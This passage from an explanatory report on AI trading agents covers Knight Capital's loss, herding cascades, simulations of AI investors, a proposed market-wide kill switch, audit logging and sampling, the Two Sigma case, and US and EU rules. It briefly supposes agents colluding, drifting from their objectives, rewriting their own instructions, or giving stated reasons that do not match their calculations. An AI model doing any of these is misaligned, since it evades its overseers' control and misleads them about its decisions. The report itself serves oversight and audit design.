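| Unintended short positions | About 3.15 billion dollars, in 74 stocks |
| Eventual loss | More than 460 million dollars |

Knight lost the money on positions that it built up in those 45 minutes, at a rate of:

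460 million ÷ 45 ≈ 10 million dollars a minute

Knight lost an average of about 10 million dollars a minute, so stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about 50 million dollars. Its positions grew by roughly 2.5 million dollars a second, so a 2 million dollar limit that could block orders would have taken effect within about a second. Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

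A firm's losses also depend on how it handles its positions after it halts automated trading. Knight's long and short positions were nearly equal in value. If it had closed only the short positions, it would have held 3.5 billion dollars of shares, and a 3 percent market fall would have cost it another 105 million.

Knight's senior staff noticed the positions at the open, so faster detection alone would not have saved the firm. They needed a way to block trading before they understood the cause. A similar failed repair could happen with AI agents, because the natural response to a bad update is to return to the previous model or instructions. That older version may not work with the current tools and settings, so staff should stop the agent first and test the older version before letting it trade.

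Knight had also received a warning the year before. After a weekend exercise in October 2011, one of its desks kept using test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced a settlement with a penalty of 12 million dollars, far less than the trading loss.

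### When every firm's exit is the same

Closing a position may be safe for one firm but harmful to the market if many firms do it together. Suppose ten funds each hold 50 million euros of the same shares, and each sells its whole holding when the price has fallen by that fund's limit. The first fund's limit is a 3 percent fall, and the others' limits are progressively larger falls, spaced at equal intervals. Each sale lowers the price by 0.5 percentage points. Bad news then lowers the price by 3 percent.

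| Gap between one fund's limit and the next | Funds that sell | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 10 | 8.0% |
| 0.6 points | 1 | 3.5% |

With the smaller gap between limits, the first fund's sale takes the price fall to 3.5 percent, past the second fund's limit of 3.4 percent, and each sale triggers the next. With the larger gap, the second fund's limit is 3.6 percent, so only the first fund sells. The example leaves out buyers attracted by the lower price, who would reduce both falls. It still shows why similar agents are a concern, because owners who use the same model to choose their limits may set them close together.

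If all ten funds blocked new orders and held their shares, the fall would stay at 3 percent. A firm that can afford to hold therefore helps the market by making that its default, though a firm with borrowed money may be unable to hold.

Breeden warned in June that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a stressed market, especially if their objectives drift. She believes regulators now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' combined behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee addressed the issue in November. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee believes such harm could arise even if every AI system does what its owner intended.

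Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also listed herd-like trading among the risks of AI in a speech reported in CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Hall warned in 2024 that AI trading could amplify outside shocks. In November 2026 he said that autonomous trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the willingness of others to buy and sell at stable prices (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These are judgements about what could happen, and the evidence behind them comes largely from simulation.

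### Do AI agents herd?

In May 2026, the ECB, the euro area's central bank, described one such simulation, in which its researchers had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of an investment fund. Investors who leave early can avoid a loss that falls on those who stay, because the fund has to sell assets to pay them. Suppose 100 investors have 1 euro each in a fund that can sell assets quickly only at a 5 percent discount. If 30 leave with their full euro, the fund must sell assets worth 31.6 euros, and the other 70 investors are left with about 98 cents each. If 60 leave, the rest have about 92 cents each. Each investor therefore has a reason to leave if it expects the others to.

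The researchers compared Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, with large language models. The Q-learning investors coordinated well, but when the fund's assets could default, they withdrew too often and made the fund more fragile. The learning bias described earlier may be part of the reason, since a single default could make an investor less likely to stay. The language models seemed to account for the structure of the situation better, but they made different predictions about what the others would do, which made the group less coordinated and harder to predict.

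The choice of AI method therefore mattered as well as the state of the economy. This is evidence against treating all AI agents as one kind of trader. But it comes from fund withdrawals, where the choice is to stay or leave, and a stock market offers many more choices.

Other experiments suggest that language models may herd less than people. Economists repeated a 2009 laboratory study of human traders, replacing the people with 32 simulated AI participants. Each participant received a private signal about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. Participants herded when they ignored their own signal and followed the crowd. The AI participants relied mainly on their own signals and made more rational decisions than the people had.

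The exception was a version of the game in which previous trades carried information that the price did not yet reflect, so following them could be profitable. The models herded in those cases when the economists explicitly guided them to maximise profit, and owners of real trading agents are likely to give much the same instruction. The economists also averaged the answers of four models that are now old, which may have smoothed out erratic behaviour.

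The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because agents can act together without copying each other. In the laboratory, each participant had its own signal. Agents that share a model and a news feed may in effect receive the same signal, and if each sensibly follows a signal to sell, they all sell. The crypto accounts described earlier, which bought one token within an hour, may have done something like this with real money. Reducing copying would not prevent such trading, but giving agents different models, data and loss limits would be more likely to help.

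The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with agents that follow simple rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England told Parliament in April that it was testing for herding, in response to criticism that it was waiting to see what happened.

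The industry responds that autonomous trading between AI systems is not yet happening. FMSB's review of wholesale markets, described at the start, supports this, and Breeden relied on it when she said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. A joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October, also supports this. Business Quarter reports that 80 percent of the financial firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions under human control, 46 percent had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

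These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI agents could cause a crash in a major market today, but a weaker reason to put off planning. The survey covers financial firms, while the fastest growth has been among retail customers, whose agents often run on a few suppliers' models. Even agents that stay within their restrictions can sell, and thousands of agents with similar restrictions may sell at the same time.

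### Circuit breakers and a market-wide AI kill switch

Exchanges can already halt trading for everyone. US stock exchanges pause trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent, normally for 15 minutes each time. At 20 percent they close for the day. Separate rules pause trading in single shares after sudden price moves, and European venues set their own thresholds for these pauses.

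A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall by a set amount, whatever the cause. This makes the decision to stop hard to dispute, but the breaker is slow to respond to a fault that has not yet moved the whole market. After Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022, prices fell about 4 percent in five minutes, well short of the 7 percent that stops the US market. Under US rules, pauses in single shares would have had to contain the fall.

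Breeden raised the possibility of something like a kill switch, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026) describes this as one of the measures the Bank is considering. In the speech itself, Breeden presents it as a question for research, along with whether markets are already resilient enough and whether public policy goals could be built into agents' objectives.

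| | Existing circuit breaker | AI kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A price move of a set size | Faulty AI behaviour, not yet defined |
| Who has to stop | Everyone in that share or market | Undecided: everyone, or only AI agents |
| Who operates it | The trading venue, by rules published in advance | Undecided |
| When trading resumes | After a set time or an auction | Undecided |

The trigger for stopping trading is the hardest part to design. AI agents that sell after bad news may be faulty or right, and the price chart looks the same either way. An authority that waited for proof would probably act too late, but if it acted on suspicion, it might stop agents that were doing nothing wrong.

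Stopping only AI agents would also require a way to recognise them. EU firms already have to mark orders that come from algorithms, but the mark applies to fixed-rule rebalancers as well as language-model agents. It also cannot show whether an order typed in by a trader was recommended by an AI model. Business Quarter describes a related problem for individual institutions, which will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

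Even with perfect labels, a selective stop could deepen a fall, because AI agents may be buying as well as selling. Suppose that traders want to sell 130 million euros of shares and buy 100 million. AI agents account for 50 million of the sales and 60 million of the purchases. Without them, 80 million of sales face only 40 million of purchases:

130 ÷ 100 = 1.3 before the stop, and 80 ÷ 40 = 2 after it

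Stopping trading for everyone avoids this imbalance but blocks people's trades too, including those that would reduce risk. It may also encourage agents to sell early if they can predict when the stop will happen.

Nobody has yet worked out which assets and markets a stop would cover. The long and short fund would have the same trouble as before if a stop covered its shares but not the futures it used as a hedge, or covered London but not New York. Cryptocurrency trades around the clock on venues in many countries, and no single authority can halt them all. It is also unclear who would pay for the loss if a stop prevented a customer whose agent was not at fault from selling, and the price was lower once trading resumed.

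## Keeping records and auditing the system

Months after a trade, the staff who watched it may have left and the supplier may have replaced the model the agent used. An independent auditor then has only the records from which to work out why the agent sent the order and whether it had permission to.

### What to keep for one order

Suppose the fund's 2.4 million euro equity sale came from a system with a strategy agent and a risk agent. Reconstructing it would take these records:

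| Record | Entry for the sale |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The mandate in force that day, its 60/40 target, and who approved it |
| Model and prompt version | The supplier's exact model name and settings, and the full text sent to each agent |
| Data seen | 1,375,000 equity shares at 48 euros and 40 million euros of bonds, with sources and times |
| Tool calls | A request for positions at 10:02 and the broker's reply |
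| Each agent's proposal | Strategy agent: sell 2.4 million; risk agent: no change |
| Limits in force | 10 million euros for the parent order; 5,000 shares for each child order |
| Blocks triggered | A child order for 5,200 shares, stopped at 11:41 |
| Human acts | A trader acknowledged the alert at 11:43; no approval was needed below 5 million |
| Order | Sell 50,000 shares, with every child order, change and cancellation |
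| Fill (the completed trade) | 50,000 shares at an average of 47.98 euros |

The firm should save the full text each agent received, because a prompt template alone doesn't show which prices and memories the agent saw. It should also record decisions not to trade, so that an auditor can find days when the agent should have rebalanced but didn't.

Software outside the agents should write the log, as with the records used for surveillance. A common way to protect the log from later editing is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes or deletes an entry, the codes after it no longer match. All the systems also need synchronised clocks, since a price feed whose clock is two seconds fast can make it seem that the agent decided before it saw the price.

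Retail customers rarely control all of these records, but they can save their written instructions, their conversations with the agent and the broker's trade confirmations.

### Rebuilding the 2.4 million euro sale

The auditor starts with the broker's record, which the fund's software cannot have altered. It shows a sale of 50,000 shares for 2,399,000 euros. Each fill carries the number of its child order, which the auditor uses to find the parent order and then the agents' decision. The fills must add up to 50,000 shares. If they came to 55,200, the system would have sent the blocked child order again on top of the full sale.

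Next, the auditor repeats the rebalancing calculation from the saved data, which should again give a sale of 2.4 million euros, or 50,000 shares. A match shows only that the order followed from the data, so the auditor also has to check the price against another source and the holdings against the broker's figures.

The last step is to check the sale against the mandate and limits that applied at 10:02 that day, because the limits may have changed since. The sale was below the 5 million euro approval threshold and within trading hours. With the matching bond purchase, it brought the year's turnover from 9.6 to 14.4 million euros, under the limit of 20 million. The auditor should confirm that the bond purchase also went through.

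### Replaying a decision after the model has changed

| Part of the system | What an auditor can replay a year later |
|---|---|
| Order formula, limits and order-splitting code | Everything, given the same code and inputs |
| Language model that is still available | The range of its answers over many runs |
| Language model that the supplier has replaced | Nothing; only its saved answers remain |
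| Market | The prices that occurred, but not how traders would have reacted to a different order |

Suppose the supplier has replaced the strategy agent's model. The auditor gives the new model the original input 300 times, and it sells 2.4 million euros of equities in only 210 of the runs. That is useful to know before the next rebalancing, but the auditor can learn almost nothing from it about the old model, and it is no reason to doubt the log.

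The auditor can still test the rest of the system without the old model. Feeding the model's saved answer into the original code should produce the same parent order, block at 11:41 and child orders. If it doesn't, either the log is incomplete or something else changed the order.

Before a supplier retires a model, a firm could run 20 past decisions through it 100 times each and store the 2,000 answers, so that a later auditor can see whether a disputed answer was typical. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it for audits, but may have to accept a weaker model.

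In PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, the law firm Polsinelli warns that a vendor may switch models under a contract written before its product had AI features. Polsinelli recommends clauses that require notice of material changes and give the customer audit rights. In the EU, ESMA expects outsourcing contracts to let the firm review the vendor's records and test documents.

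### How many decisions to check

Code can check every order against the mandate's limits on size, hours and instruments, so auditors need to sample only for questions that take judgement, such as whether the evidence supported the trade or whether an approver really examined it.

As with repeated test runs, a random sample of 300 is enough to catch fairly common errors. If 1 percent of decisions breach the mandate, the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The same sample is much weaker against rarer breaches:

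| Share of decisions that breach the mandate | Chance that 300 decisions include one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 3% |

If the auditor finds two breaches among the 300, the best estimate of the breach rate is 0.67 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1 percent.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every breach. An auditor who spots only 80 percent of them has a 91 percent chance of finding one, and would need to check about 373 decisions to raise that chance back to 95 percent.

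The sample must also be random across the whole period. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions on each of 250 days, and its 100 breaches all fall on five days when a data feed was faulty. An auditor who picks ten days at random and checks 30 decisions from each will check 300 decisions, but has only a 19 percent chance of including at least one of the five bad days.

To find rare but expensive errors, the auditor should separately examine every hard block, every overridden warning and every change to a limit. The auditor should keep these results apart from the random sample, because including cases chosen for looking suspicious would inflate the estimated breach rate. The 60/40 fund needs no sample, since an auditor can check all its orders.

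### Two Sigma and the unauthorised model changes

Checking trades against the mandate can miss a change to the model that produced them. Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades largely on forecasts from statistical models, had this problem for years, according to a settled SEC order from January 2025. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

By March 2019, Two Sigma employees had recognised that many staff could change the database holding some models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into forecasts. The employees understood that this weakness could harm clients' returns, but the firm did not fix it until August 2023 and had no adequate written procedures for dealing with it in the meantime.

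During that time, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. As a result, Two Sigma made investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. In September 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged a former researcher at the firm with fraud, alleging that he had altered models to increase his pay.

The SEC found that Two Sigma had breached its duty to its clients and failed to supervise the employee. The firm paid $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The SEC also found that Two Sigma had separately broken whistleblower protection rules by requiring departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. This requirement could discourage the people most likely to know about such problems from reporting them.

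No AI agent was involved in this case. The altered models could produce orders of ordinary size in permitted securities, so the orders could pass pre-trade controls that were working properly. Rerunning the models would have produced the same orders, so an auditor would have had to compare the parameters in use with the last approved set to find the changes.

For a trading agent, the parameters include its instructions, model settings, memory and list of tools. The firm can calculate a short code from the approved files and have the order gateway block trades if the live files produce a different code. Memory changes with every decision, so it needs a log of additions instead. According to ESMA, EU firms must already approve, timestamp and record every material change. The Two Sigma case is a reason to enforce that approval with access rights, because a person who can change a model without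 permission can also leave the change out of the record. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions has the same access as the Two Sigma employee had.

### Retention and annual reviews

In the EU, the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to keep relevant data on their orders and transactions for five years. In the United States, SEC rules require brokers to keep order records for at least three years and investment advisers to keep theirs for five. None of these rules was written with prompts in mind. A firm that kept its orders for five years but deleted its agents' inputs after 30 days could prove that it sold 50,000 shares but not why it sold them. It is safer to keep everything in the first table for as long as the order record.

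Article 9 of RTS 6 requires firms to assess their algorithmic trading every year and issue a validation report. The assessment covers the systems, algorithms and strategies, their governance and approval, business continuity arrangements, and overall compliance with MiFID II's rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA expects firms to state whether they comply with each relevant article of RTS 6 and give clear reasons for their overall conclusion. ESMA also wants supervisors to look at how the assessment deals with AI.

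For a firm running the fund's agents, some entries might look like this:

| Article of RTS 6 | Subject | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Compliance staff's understanding | Notes of meetings with the engineers; a test in which staff predict the effect of a changed input |
| 10 | Stress tests | Results at twice peak volume, including the model supplier's limit on calls |
| 12 | Kill switch | Time taken to cancel all open orders with the vendor's service switched off |
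| 15 | Pre-trade controls | Every limit, its last test and how often it triggered |

The risk management function is primarily responsible for the assessment. Internal audit must review it, if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management must approve it. Risk managers help set the pre-trade controls and may own a risk agent, so they are partly judging their own work. Internal audit can correct for this conflict of interest, but in a small firm without internal audit, only senior managers can challenge the result.

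The US Market Access Rule requires brokers to review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year and to document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The SEC found Knight Capital's 2012 certificate defective because it left out the statement that the firm's controls complied with the rule. A certificate covers the controls around the agent, not the quality of its trades.

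### The gap in US bank guidance

For 15 years, US banks relied on a document called SR 11-7 to manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued the same guidance.

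SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

If a bank ran the fund's system, only some of its parts would therefore be in scope. The forecast of trading volume would be included. The 60/40 formula would be excluded because it is arithmetic, as would a strategy agent built on a language model, because it is generative and agentic. A reinforcement-learning trader is harder to classify because it acts on its own but generates no text.

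The exclusion weakens an argument FMSB made two months earlier, that AI has no clear need for separate rules because frameworks such as SR 11-7 apply equally to AI and conventional models. The argument still holds for a model that forecasts volume, but a US bank can no longer cite this guidance as covering a language-model agent.

SR 26-2 does not cover these systems, but the Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance is not enforceable, though supervisors can act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that regulators were also relying on consumer protection law and on their guidance about outside suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*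 describes a proposal to replace the 2023 supplier guidance with a less prescriptive version. Comments on the proposal closed on 16 November.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) closed part of the gap on 4 November by announcing a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework is for the regulator's own examiners and creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC (2026) bases risk on the consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

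The OCC's framework says banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or if a supplier can change it. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that US regulators were already asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions.

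The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the April bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also promised that a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". Regulators use such requests to gather evidence and opinions before deciding whether to act. There was no sign of it by the end of November. A separate FDIC request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' computer systems.

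### Trading under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, sets strict duties for high-risk ones, requires openness towards users for limited-risk ones, and has no specific rules for the rest. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, before it goes on the market.

AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, according to ESMA, but the list is reviewed every year. A trading agent may still be a limited-risk system if it is meant to interact directly with people. An agent that discusses trades with retail customers in an app would probably qualify, and its provider would have to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI. The fund's rebalancer, which exchanges messages only with other software, probably would not qualify.

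Firms have to fit any AI Act duties into the governance that RTS 6 already requires. The yearly self-assessment is a convenient time to check whether the Act's high-risk list has changed.

### How much a firm must be able to explain

The dispute over explanation, discussed earlier for agents' transcripts, affects what an auditor can demand. Article 2 of RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in contact with the people who know them in detail. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

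FMSB replies that it may not always be possible to trace an advanced model's output back to particular inputs. It prefers to monitor outputs and rely on independent controls.

The two positions are closer than they sound if an explanation need not describe the model's inner workings. A firm can explain which part of an order the AI determined, and can use the rerun test described earlier to show how the order responds to its inputs. Suppose the strategy agent says it sold equities because their price had risen. Staff rerun the decision with a price of 47 euros instead of 48, which makes the correct sale smaller:

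60% × 104.625 million − 64.625 million = −1.85 million euros

If the agent still sells 2.4 million in nearly every run, it didn't calculate the order from the price it was given, and its stated reason is wrong. Such evidence would give compliance staff the general understanding that Article 2 requires, without anyone having to interpret the model's internal calculations.

Monitoring outputs works best when errors show up quickly. A forecast of the next hour's volume produces thousands of results a year, but an agent that resets a fund's target weights each quarter produces only four. As the arithmetic on track records showed, it can take years to distinguish even a good strategy from luck. Independent controls would limit the damage in the meantime, but they could not detect that the weights were badly chosen. A firm therefore has to examine such an agent's reasoning and test it by changing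 the inputs.

FMSB gives an example in which monitoring is not enough. An AI model reads a dealer's notes on a client and recommends a worse price for that client. If the client objects, the dealer may be unable to say what caused the change or show that it was fair.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a US framework under which examiners judge a system's risk by several factors, including whether its outputs can be explained or traced, how autonomous it is, and whether its actions can be reversed. Under this approach, a bank could use an agent it cannot fully explain, but could expect examiners to look for tighter limits and closer oversight.
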